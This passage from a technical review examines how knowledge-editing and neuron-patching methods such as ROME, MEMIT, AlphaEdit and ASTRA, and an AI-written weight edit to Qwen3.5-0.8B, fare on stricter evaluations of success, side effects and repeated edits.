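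A patch might also activate dormant links between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies links that exist only because everything has to pass through the narrow residual stream. Such links can be strong even between features that never occur together in ordinary text. The paper notes that many links in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the features at either end were never active together. If a steering vector made both features active at once, the link would start to affect the model's computation, and tests of the unpatched model on ordinary text would not have revealed this effect.

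### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

Finding where the model stores the faulty behaviour and changing only that part might limit side effects. ROME's developers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicted the right answer, then restored the original activations at a given layer. That layer's tracing effect is how much of the right answer's probability returns.

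Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, traced each one, and used ROME to rewrite it at nine layers. At layer 6, the default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent.

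ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar when the team scored edits by whether neighbouring facts stayed the same. The tests covered only short factual prompts in English, on two models no larger than GPT-J.

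Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere in the model. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others add. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the stored fact, so its success is not evidence that the developer found the faulty part. This explanation fits Gu and colleagues' results on code models, where the neurons behind a failure were mostly not the best ones to change.

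### When a little of a vector does something different

A rank-one weight edit is a form of activation steering. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, makes this point about an edit by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model unrelated to the ASTRA repair method. GPT-6 Astra was asked to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, and it wrote a program that changed some of Qwen's weights so that Qwen repeated itself less. The edit is equivalent to adding a fixed direction to the activations, scaled by a linear function of the current activations.

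ROME's formula has the same structure, with $v_*-Wk_*$ as the direction and the leakage as the strength. Ordinary steering adds the full vector on every input, so its leakage is always 100 percent. A conditional method such as CAST is meant to have 100 percent leakage on matching inputs and zero on the rest.

A vector can have a completely different effect at 20 percent strength than at full strength, so a landmark with 20 percent leakage won't necessarily lean a little towards Paris. Hewitt (2026) shows this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$ such that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers a language model towards task $i$ and none of the others. One task was to make responses negative in tone. In a second experiment, two vectors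 each steered towards a different task, while their sum steered towards a third task unrelated to either.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. Hewitt's vectors violate two parts of it, that a longer vector means more of the concept and that adding vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they show that such behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how often it would occur in a vector made by averaging activations from refused and answered prompts. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but rejects the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, arguing that averages of activations are strange objects too.

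In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla made ordinary steering vectors for 950 concepts in the small open model Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four methods at five layers. Shukla then used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into components. The component for the intended concept was among the 20 strongest in at most 0.4 percent of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because its components are only estimates of what the model represents. Still, producing the right behaviour is weak evidence that a vector represents only the intended concept.

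Test results at one steering strength may therefore not hold at another. Two patches that each pass on their own also need a joint test, since together they may have an effect that neither has alone.

### What a proof of repair covers

For some neural networks, a repair can be proven to work. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) starts with a specification, a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for each. Solving directly for the new weights is impractical because changing a weight changes what the network calculates from its active neurons and can also change which neurons are active.

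They separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are active. The second uses that pattern to calculate the output, and the repair changes only this copy. If the repair changes one layer's weights by $\Delta$, the output for an input $x$ becomes

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\Delta$$

where $J_x$ is a matrix of derivatives that doesn't depend on $\Delta$. Each requirement on the output is now a linear inequality. A standard solver finds the smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can.

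The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the input is a single number, and the output has to be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The graph over that interval consists of two straight lines that meet at $x=1$, so checking 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. Reducing one weight by 0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at those points, which proves that the output is within bounds over the whole interval. At $x=2$, which the proof doesn't cover, the same change moves the output from −1 to −0.6, further than at any point in the interval. Even the smallest weight change that meets a specification can therefore have its largest effect on inputs outside it.

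Damage outside the specification has to be measured, and it varied a lot. In an image classifier with about 728,000 weights, repairing the layer that caused the least damage corrected all 752 images in the specification and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Repairing early layers could lower it much more. Further training on the same images instead lowered it by at least 13 points. In a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, the repair caused no errors in 5,466 sampled situations that the network had handled correctly. It also corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 situations, all outside the specification, that the network had got wrong.

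The stronger kind of proof is poorly suited to language models because attention is not piecewise linear, and nobody can write "every way of asking for instructions to build a pipe bomb" as a set of inequalities. A finite list of prompts is easier to specify, but running the patched model on those prompts would establish as much about its answers as a proof would. For a finite list, the proof also shows that no smaller change to that layer would have worked.

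### From one matrix to a whole model

ROME's formula implies that an edit will do the most damage to other facts about the same subject. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. To control everything the models knew, they trained small GPT-2-type models, with 6, 12 or 24 layers, on invented facts that linked 200 entities by 50 relations. After they changed facts with ROME, facts with the same relation but a different subject remained intact at least 99 percent of the time in every model, compared with between 17 and 57 percent for facts about the same subject. They also calculated that the edit acted more strongly, on average, on the keys for facts about the same subject in all six models.

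The algebra correctly predicted which facts were at risk, but it poorly predicted how many would change. In the 24-layer model with the most damage, the edit acted on facts about a different subject about 80 percent as strongly as on facts about the same subject. Yet 99.8 percent of the different-subject facts survived, compared with only 17 percent of the same-subject facts. In one of the six-layer models, the edit acted about five times as strongly on same-subject facts as on different-subject facts, but 57 percent of the same-subject facts survived. One likely reason is that an answer changes only when the shift caused by the edit is large enough to put another answer ahead, and the size required depends on the fact and on what later layers do with the shift.

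Later layers also determine the kind of damage. The formula gives the direction of the shift in the residual stream, but a shift towards "Paris" could make the model say that another landmark is in Paris, become less sure of a correct answer, or do something unrelated, as Hewitt's vectors did at different strengths. To find out which, someone has to run the patched model and judge its answers.

A developer can compute leakage for every prompt in a large collection and have human reviewers judge the answers to the prompts with the largest leakage first. The ranking should ignore the sign, because keys like $k_2$ in the worked example have large negative leakage. These keys have no direct overlap with the target, so a search for prompts similar to the target would probably miss them.

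## Experiments on editing stored facts

Facts are convenient for testing internal patches because a fact has a short right answer and researchers can easily list other facts that should stay the same. In early experiments, edits to facts looked almost perfect, but they have since scored much lower on tougher tests. The problems after one edit also differ from those after a hundred.

### How researchers score an edit

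*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME and a dataset called CounterFact. Each of the dataset's 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, so researchers can tell that an answer came from the edit rather than from training. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

After the edit, the researcher asks the model to complete a sentence about Darrieux's mother tongue. The edit counts as a success if the model gives "English" a higher probability than "French". The paraphrase score uses the same comparison on rewordings of the sentence. The neighbourhood score measures locality with prompts about other people whose mother tongue is French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". On these prompts, the model must still give "French" a higher probability than "English".

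In earlier work, edits succeeded on tests like these about 96 percent of the time, according to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). One reason the rate is so high is that CounterFact's scores compare the probabilities of only two words. If the edited model gives "English" a probability of 2 percent and "French" 1 percent, the edit passes, although the model will nearly always answer something else. The Montesquieu prompt has the same weakness, since the edited model could prefer "German" and still pass.

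The neighbourhood prompts also never mention Darrieux. ROME's formula implies that the edit acts at full strength on her name, so these prompts don't test for side effects where they are most likely.

### Prompts that mention the edited subject

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made one change to the neighbourhood test, putting the edited fact in front of each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They made one edit at a time, using ROME, constrained fine-tuning (ordinary training on the new fact, with a limit on how far each weight can move) or MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers and can write many facts at once.

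| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | Neighbourhood score, standard prompts | With the edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, probably because the word "English" has just appeared, so the edited models should be compared with it on the same prompts. ROME lowers the score by four points on the standard test and by 30 on the new, harder one. The drop grows from one point to 23 for MEMIT, and from four to nine for constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT looks safest on the standard test, and fine-tuning looks safest on the new one. But fine-tuning works less well on paraphrases, so it has fewer side effects partly because its fix is less complete.

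An edit can change what a model says about unrelated topics. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Afterward, mentioning the Louvre in a prompt could lead the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a test comparing only the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" would miss. To detect such shifts, the researchers measured how much the probabilities of all possible next words changed. In GPT-J, ROME's edits changed these probabilities about five times as much when the prompt began with the edited fact as when it didn't.

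### Facts that should have changed too

An edit can also change too little. A model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. The leading editing methods often failed to update the implied facts. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best on the benchmark.

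*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models generally perform worse as questions require more steps, and that they do worst on two-hop questions in this benchmark. After an edit that changes a company's chief executive, "Where was the company's chief executive born?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to find the new person and then the birthplace. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that the hardest category is logical generalisation, which covers inferences like the one about Jack Depp's sister. Both results show that the edits are incomplete. After a developer edits in a new chief executive, the model will probably still draw some conclusions from the old one.

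### Single edits that break the model

In rare cases, a single edit ruins the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J. They measured each copy's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to ordinary human text. A small set of edits made perplexity extremely high. The 30 worst copies did far worse than the unedited model on three general tests, and when the team had one of them write text, it produced nonsense.

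Single ROME edits also caused collapse in GPT-2-XL and Llama2-7b. Two edits to GPT-2-XL show how badly a locality test can mislead:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | Score on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a product called Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 (pass) | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Home of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 (fail) | 68 | 70.8% |

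The first edit passed the locality test even though it reduced the model's performance almost to chance. The second edit failed the test but did much less damage to the model's common-sense reasoning.

An editing method called KN, which looks for the neurons most associated with a fact and changes them, did even worse. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested KN and three other methods on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, using eight tasks that included reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. A single KN edit to LLaMA-1 changed less than 1 percent of its weights but reduced its scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero.

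Collapse is severe but can be avoided. Yang and colleagues saw no collapse when they applied ROME to ZsRE, another common set of test facts, and a perplexity check on 50 sentences was enough to find the broken models. Part of the problem was probably that ROME's original code handled keys inconsistently, a flaw corrected in the version used in the group's 2025 paper.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

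*The Mirage of Model Editing* examines whether an edited model gives users the right answer. The usual test gives the model help that a user can't. Suppose the edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The test supplies "Wilhelm" before checking the second word, whatever the model wrote first, a technique called teacher forcing. It also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the right one.

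The team built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions, and edited models to add answers to questions they had got wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average when the model wrote its own answers. To explain this result, the team took 3,000 of the questions and used Llama-3-8b to make the test more realistic one step at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

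| Test conditions (one edit at a time) | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| The prompt includes an instruction to answer the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
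| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

WISE keeps new facts in a separate memory next to the original weights. For all four methods, scores drop most when the model has to finish its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer, then kept writing and spoiled it. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as wrong, so the last row counts some answers that contain the right fact as wrong. For ROME, 78 percent is closer to the share of edits that inserted the new fact, and 56 percent is closer to the share that gave the user a correct answer without repetition. Both are far below 98.5 percent. Reworded questions were even harder. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's success on reworded QAEdit questions fell from 74.4 percent under the usual test to 41.1 percent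 under the realistic one.

Side effects looked much milder. After one ROME edit, 92 to 96 percent of answers to unrelated QAEdit questions still matched the old ones, depending on the model. A mismatch on 4 to 8 percent of unrelated questions is a lot for a patch to one fact, even if some of the new answers are no worse, though the paper treats it as little impact. With fine-tuning instead of ROME, only 61 percent of Llama-3-8b's answers matched.

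### Answers that become less stable

Even an edit that passes every standard test can make a model's answers less consistent. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is edited to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson has changed teams. When asked whether Thompson's teammate Steph Curry has ever changed teams, the edited model generates an answer in which Curry won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still had perfect scores for success and locality, because such tests usually check only the first word or so of the answer.

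To detect this sort of damage, the team asked each question in several wordings and sampled several answers to each. They averaged two kinds of variation, between answers to the same wording and between wordings, to get an uncertainty $U$. The measure of damage is its relative growth:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

Uncertainty rose in every combination of method, model and dataset tested. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3 8B, it rose by 12 to 86 percent.

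Human judges also saw a decline when they rated answers from 0 to 5 on 20 main questions, which the edits targeted, and some related ones. With AlphaEdit, ratings fell from 3.90 to 3.50 on the main questions and from 3.60 to 2.90 on one group of related questions. These ratings are too noisy to rank the methods, because even before any edit, scores on the main questions ranged from 3.05 to 3.90 depending on which method the researchers were about to use.

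Damage to the weights does not explain all of the growth in uncertainty, because uncertainty also grew with IKE, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. On Llama 3 8B, it grew by 40 percent on ZsRE with IKE and by 44 percent with ROME. A model may become less certain when it has to give an answer that conflicts with its training, however it gets the new information.

The same paper has more direct evidence that the standard scores are insensitive. Removing the penalty that ROME's search uses to protect the subject's other associations lowered the locality score only from 98.39 to 98.28 percent. Either the penalty has almost no effect after a single edit, or the test can't detect the effect.

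### Which facts cause the most damage

Using invented facts, Takahashi and colleagues showed that ROME mostly harms other facts about the same subject. Some of their models learned a network of facts in which a few entities had many connections and most had few, much as famous people and places have more connections than others in the real world. In these models, the number of connections a subject had correlated strongly with the accuracy lost after editing it (0.82 to 0.94, depending on the model's size). The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33 in networks with evenly spread connections.

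Edits to well-connected subjects probably do more damage partly because those subjects have more facts to damage. Even so, correcting a fact about France is riskier than correcting one about a little-known village. Among facts about the same subject, those whose relation resembled the edited one were more likely to change. For example, editing a person's birthplace may be more likely to change the model's answer about where they live than about their occupation.

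A single edit more often produces an incomplete fix than widespread damage. With ROME or MEMIT on models of seven or eight billion weights, most unrelated answers stay intact, but the new fact often fails to appear in a usable answer. Regressions occur mostly in prompts that mention the subject and in other facts about it, which the standard tests don't cover. A developer can test both fairly easily, and a quick perplexity check will rule out collapse.

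### What happens after many edits

A company that corrects facts regularly will apply each edit to a model that already contains the earlier ones. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made up to 1,000 edits in sequence in their main experiments and tracked general ability. The table gives MMLU scores; random guessing scores about 25 percent. PMET is another method that edits feed-forward weights.

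| Edits in sequence, Llama2-7B | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| 500 | not reported | 0% | 45.6% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0% | 45.7% |

Scores near zero are worse than guessing because the model no longer produces usable answers. After 10,000 edits, models returned empty strings or random characters. The damage starts suddenly, so a test after 20 edits is a poor predictor of performance after 50. The number of edits a model can tolerate also depends on the model. PMET did no visible harm to Llama2-7B in 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's scores to zero within 20.

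Gu, Xu and colleagues found that ROME's changes to the matrix it edits in GPT-2 XL grew steadily with more edits. After one edit, 10 percent of the matrix's entries had changed by more than 17 percent of their original value, and after 15 edits, 52 percent had changed by that much.

A good general score doesn't show that the edits have lasted. *The Mirage of Model Editing* made 1,000 edits in sequence and then asked the edited questions again, letting the models write their own answers. Average success across methods was 12.4 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat, 8.9 percent on Mistral-7b and 6.5 percent on Llama-3-8b. Plain fine-tuning, one edit at a time, did best, with 53.1 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat and 45.4 percent on Mistral-7b. ROME's success rate was 0.1 percent on all three models. GRACE, which also stores new facts outside the original weights, left every unrelated answer intact, but no more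 than 2.2 percent of its edits worked. In a smaller experiment, MEMIT made 100 edits in five batches, and later batches undid earlier ones. Putting all the edits into one batch helped MEMIT, but its success on 1,000 edits stayed below 30 percent on Llama-3-8b, the model used for this test.

The two studies got conflicting results with MEND, in which an auxiliary network computes the weight changes. Li and colleagues found Llama2-7B-chat's MMLU score intact after 1,000 MEND edits. In the *Mirage* experiment, the same model answered no questions correctly after 1,000 edits, whether about the edited facts or unrelated ones. The edits in the first study may have barely affected the model, because Li and colleagues tested its general ability but didn't check whether the edits had worked.

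Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models suffer less, but their figures give this little support. They edited Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, the one-billion model still scored 25 percent on MMLU, while the 12-billion model scored 3 percent. All the models scored close to chance before editing, so the test could show little about what they had lost. With MEMIT, models of every size kept their scores through 100 edits.

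Their finding that editing weakens safety rests on two tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen checks whether it recognises hate speech. With ROME, Llama2-7B-chat's TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2 to 29.1 percent after 20 edits and to 25.0 percent after 50, by which point its general ability had also collapsed. After 100 edits the model could no longer answer MMLU questions, yet its TruthfulQA score was back up to 29.7 percent, almost the original level, which makes the test a poor guide to safety. Neither test checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so whether correcting facts weakens refusals remains an open question.

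### Can better methods prevent the damage?

Designers of editing methods have responded by restricting what an edit can change. Gu, Xu and colleagues proposed RECT, which starts from the weight changes calculated by a method such as ROME. It ranks them by size relative to the original weights, keeps the top 40 percent and cancels the rest. Edits trimmed this way kept more than 94 percent of their success and paraphrase scores, and locality improved. GPT-2 XL also kept more of its ability to summarise and answer questions, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Trimming therefore helped here, although it did not make GenProg's patches to ordinary programs safer. The paper does not establish whether the benefit lasts as the number of edits grows.

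AlphaEdit, which is designed to keep edits away from the keys of sampled facts, has the best record on standard tests. In the small human-rated experiment, its single edits scored 96.6 percent for success and 96.2 percent for locality, compared with 91.6 and 84.1 percent for ROME. It also handles many more edits than ROME before it fails, but by 2,000 edits its score on neighbouring facts had fallen by 21 points.

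AlphaEdit's advantage is smaller on the uncertainty measure. On Llama 3 8B, uncertainty grew less with AlphaEdit than with ROME on all three datasets (24 to 49 percent compared with 44 to 58 percent). On Qwen2.5-7B there was almost no difference. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities* calculates that AlphaEdit's projection protects fewer than 20 of more than 10,000 directions, which suggests a reason for the small advantage. Adding protection can also slow the search for an edit. When the team penalized ROME for acting on the keys of five chosen entities, the search took longer, and with a strong penalty it had not converged after 1,000 steps.

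The *Mirage* experiments did not include AlphaEdit or RECT, so its figures for freely written answers don't directly measure either method. For the older methods that change weights in place, the evidence is clear enough to rule out long series of edits. ROME was reasonably safe for about ten edits on the 7-billion-parameter models but ruinous by 100, and even the methods that preserved general ability varied greatly between models. AlphaEdit makes longer series possible, but a loss of that size on neighbouring facts is a serious regression for a product that people rely on for facts. Anyone who makes hundreds of edits should test the final model as a whole and retest the earliest edits, because checking each edit only when it is made doesn't show whether it survives later ones.

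## Experiments on repairing a failing skill through a few neurons

A fact can be stated in a few words, but writing a working program takes hundreds of tokens, and a patch to that skill has to work on nearly all of them. Two attempts at this kind of repair date from late 2026. ASTRA patched code models that use outdated library functions, and in an unrelated edit, GPT-6 Astra modified Qwen3.5-0.8B.

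### How ASTRA builds a patch

Gu and colleagues tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks that each need a library function that has changed. ASTRA receives a correct program and a prompt that explains the change and describes the task. The patched model then gets the same task, worded differently and without the explanation, and must write a program that passes a set of tests.

ASTRA first feeds the model the correct program token by token and examines the scores, called logits, that the model gives each possible next token. A token that leads another by 5 logits is about 150 times as likely. ASTRA counts a token in the correct program as failing if it leads the highest-scoring alternative by less than 5. In the `wait_for` example, the correct program closes the bracket, but the model gives a higher score to a comma, which would introduce the outdated `loop` argument. ASTRA does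 this for four phrasings of the prompt so that the patch won't depend on one wording.

It then scores each feed-forward neuron $j$ by its effect on the failing tokens:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{t} \left|\frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t\cdot w_j)}{s_t}\right|$$

Here $k_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation at failing token $t$, and $w_j$ is its write vector. The vector $c_t$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours the right token over its rival, and $s_t$ is a scaling factor. ASTRA keeps the top-scoring neurons in the quarter of the layers with the highest totals. On average, these are less than 1 percent of the model's feed-forward neurons.

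The third step calculates what those neurons should write. Let $\gamma_t$ be the extra lead that token $t$ needs, $\lambda_u$ the strength of the correction for token $u$, and $A_{tu}$ the effect of one unit of that correction on token $t$'s lead. ASTRA solves for all the strengths together:

$$A\lambda = \gamma$$

The tokens share neurons, so correcting one affects the others. Suppose two tokens' leads must rise by 4 and 2 logits, and each unit of correction for one token lowers the other's lead by half a logit. Corrections of 4 and 2 would then raise the leads by only 3 and 0. Solving for both corrections together gives about 6.7 and 5.3, which produce the required increases. When Gu and colleagues made ASTRA correct the tokens one after another instead, its success rate fell by 34 percentage points.

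The equations cover only the direct path from a neuron to the output, but later layers also react to the change. ASTRA therefore rechecks the patched model and solves for whatever still fails, for up to ten rounds. Reducing the required lead from 5 logits to 1 lowered success by 31 points, probably because a narrow lead is lost when the prompt is new and the model continues from its own words.

### The targeting gap

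The neurons identified as responsible for a failure are mostly not the best ones to change. Gu and colleagues call this mismatch the targeting gap. To find the best neurons, they calculated the patch ASTRA would make if it could change every neuron in the selected layers, then noted which neurons contributed most to it. Even ASTRA's own score mostly picked other neurons. The two groups overlapped by 15 to 20 percent on average, and never by more than 29 percent in 1,332 repairs. Unrelated groups would overlap by about 2 percent, so the score is still better than chance.

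The gap arises because a neuron's score depends partly on how strongly its write vector already pushes for or against the right token. A patch supplies new content for the write vector, so the old content hardly matters. A good carrier needs to be active at the failing tokens and inactive elsewhere.

ASTRA works despite the gap because many different groups of neurons can carry a successful patch. Its patches keep most of what the neurons wrote before and add a component almost at right angles to the old write vector. They don't change the first 58 percent of the layers. This looks more like an override near the output than a correction of what the model learned about the library, although the experiments don't settle this.

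### Did the models learn the new interface?

The table shows Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with its first program. STAR, the strongest competing method on average, also changes selected neurons, but it computes its patch differently and needs eight rounds of updates.

| Pass@1 | MiniCPM5-1B | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, unpatched | 7.4% | 17.4% | 20.3% |
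| Python, STAR | 25.1% | 39.7% | 44.1% |
| Python, ASTRA | 40.2% | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| Rust, unpatched | 6.2% | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| Rust, STAR | 45.2% | 64.0% | 72.5% |
| Rust, ASTRA | 77.1% | 90.8% | 82.8% |

ASTRA averaged 66.7 percent over the six combinations, compared with 48.4 percent for STAR and 20.1 percent for the unpatched models. ASTRA's fix was therefore incomplete on a third of the tasks, even though it was given a correct program for each one.

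The patches still worked when the prompt was reworded. On a third of the tasks, Gu and colleagues replaced the test prompt with a terse specification unlike any of the four phrasings ASTRA had used. The unpatched models' average fell from 17.4 to 13.6 percent, while the average with ASTRA's patches rose from 64.7 to 70.9 percent. The specification names the required function, which may help a patched model more than an unpatched one, but a patch that depended on the old wording should have done worse.

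Gu and colleagues built each patch from a correct program that solves the same task as the test. A patch could therefore pass by making the model more likely to reproduce that program, without making it any better at using the function elsewhere. To tell these apart, they could have asked the patched model for an unrelated program that calls `wait_for`, but they report no such test. They also made every repair on a fresh copy of the model, whereas a new library release may change dozens of functions at once.

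### What ASTRA did to unrelated code

Gu and colleagues measured side effects on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They patched each model to solve one problem, then checked 32 others, and repeated this for 132 problems. BLEU measures how closely the model's text matches the reference program.

| Change on the 32 other problems | MiniCPM5-1B | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
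| BLEU, ASTRA | −4.11% | −0.14% | −2.03% |
| BLEU, STAR | −1.66% | +0.16% | −1.59% |
| BLEU, AlphaEdit | −10.77% | −1.42% | −4.83% |
| Tokens predicted correctly, ASTRA | −0.69 points | +0.45 points | +0.81 points |

The damage was worst on the smallest model, where the same number of changed neurons is a larger share of the total. On the larger models the damage was small, and some scores rose.

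These figures are reassuring only about a narrow range of behaviour. The patches in this test taught the models HumanEval solutions, not library changes. The researchers also supplied the correct preceding tokens, which made edited models look better than they were in the *Mirage* experiments on facts, and they did not run the 32 programs to see whether they still worked. They did not test ordinary conversation, refusals of requests for malicious code, or whether a patched model can still write for the old version of the library, which many companies keep using for years. Gu and colleagues recommend a regression check before anyone accepts a patch.

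### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a looping model

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats lines such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it.

GPT-6 Astra could write Python programs and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems, as honnibal points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026). It therefore had more to work with than the raw numbers, which some readers thought were all it used to find the fault. Its instructions also named looping as a possible problem, according to ZhiW.

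Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the method from the published logs. GPT-6 Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one piece of useful reasoning and one version that went round in circles. It averaged Qwen's activations over each kind of text and took the difference as the loop direction, $u$. It then changed the write vectors of neurons in layers 15 and 19:

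$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha=1$, the neuron no longer writes anything along $u$. With $\alpha=6$, a neuron that used to write an amount $a$ along $u$ writes $-5a$, so it now pushes the model away from looping. GPT-6 Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction, as a control | 12.5% |
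| All neurons, $\alpha=1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\alpha=3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha=6$ | 55% |

The final edit, in the last row, covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, collects the results on new questions:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
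| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

Others have reproduced the finished edit's scores, but finding the edit involved some luck. Takehi and colleagues ran one search for each budget of practice batches. Maier notes that with a budget of 25 batches instead of 50, the search produced an edit that scored only 14.1 percent on MATH-500.

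### The unedited model with thinking switched off

The 40-point gain is measured against a model that almost never finishes. Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking off. In that setting, the unedited model scores 44 to 52 percent on MATH-500 with the same token limit, according to an independent re-run reported in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports 41.0 percent under slightly different settings. So the edit raised a broken mode to about the level users could already get by turning thinking off.

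It also seems to help only when there is such an obstacle to remove. Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and Gemma's mathematics score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra added a second edit, for spatial reasoning, to the public Qwen patch. The result was slightly worse than the first patch alone (31 correct answers out of 128 compared with 34, and 65 out of 200 compared with 69) and no better than random changes of the same size.

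### Many different patches stop the loops

If the edit had removed the cause of the looping, one might expect patches elsewhere in the model to fail. Several succeeded.

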